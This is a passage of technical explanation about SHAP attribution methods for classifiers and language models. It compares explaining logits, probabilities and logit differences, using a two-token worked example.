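For the logit, Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP are exact. For the probability, both divide the rise of 0.38 in the ratio 4 to −2, which overstates the effect of both tokens. B lowers the probability by 0.38 if it is added first, but by only 0.10 if A has already raised the probability close to 1, and the exact Shapley value averages the two. Gradient SHAP also needs more draws for the probability, because the scores from one draw can sum to anything between 0.21 and 0.50, while every draw for the logit gives exactly 4 and −2. In a deep network the logit is not linear in the tokens either, but explaining the probability adds one more nonlinear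 step.

Chen and colleagues point out that a probability is easier for non-specialists to understand than a logit. It also reflects competition between classes, which a single logit does not. For example, if a token adds 5 to the logits of both "positive" and "negative", it scores 5 when the "positive" logit is explained, although it has no effect on the prediction. Explaining the difference between the two logits gives this token a score of zero and avoids the final sigmoid. For a language model, the corresponding difference is the logit of the chosen next token minus the logit of a specific alternative.
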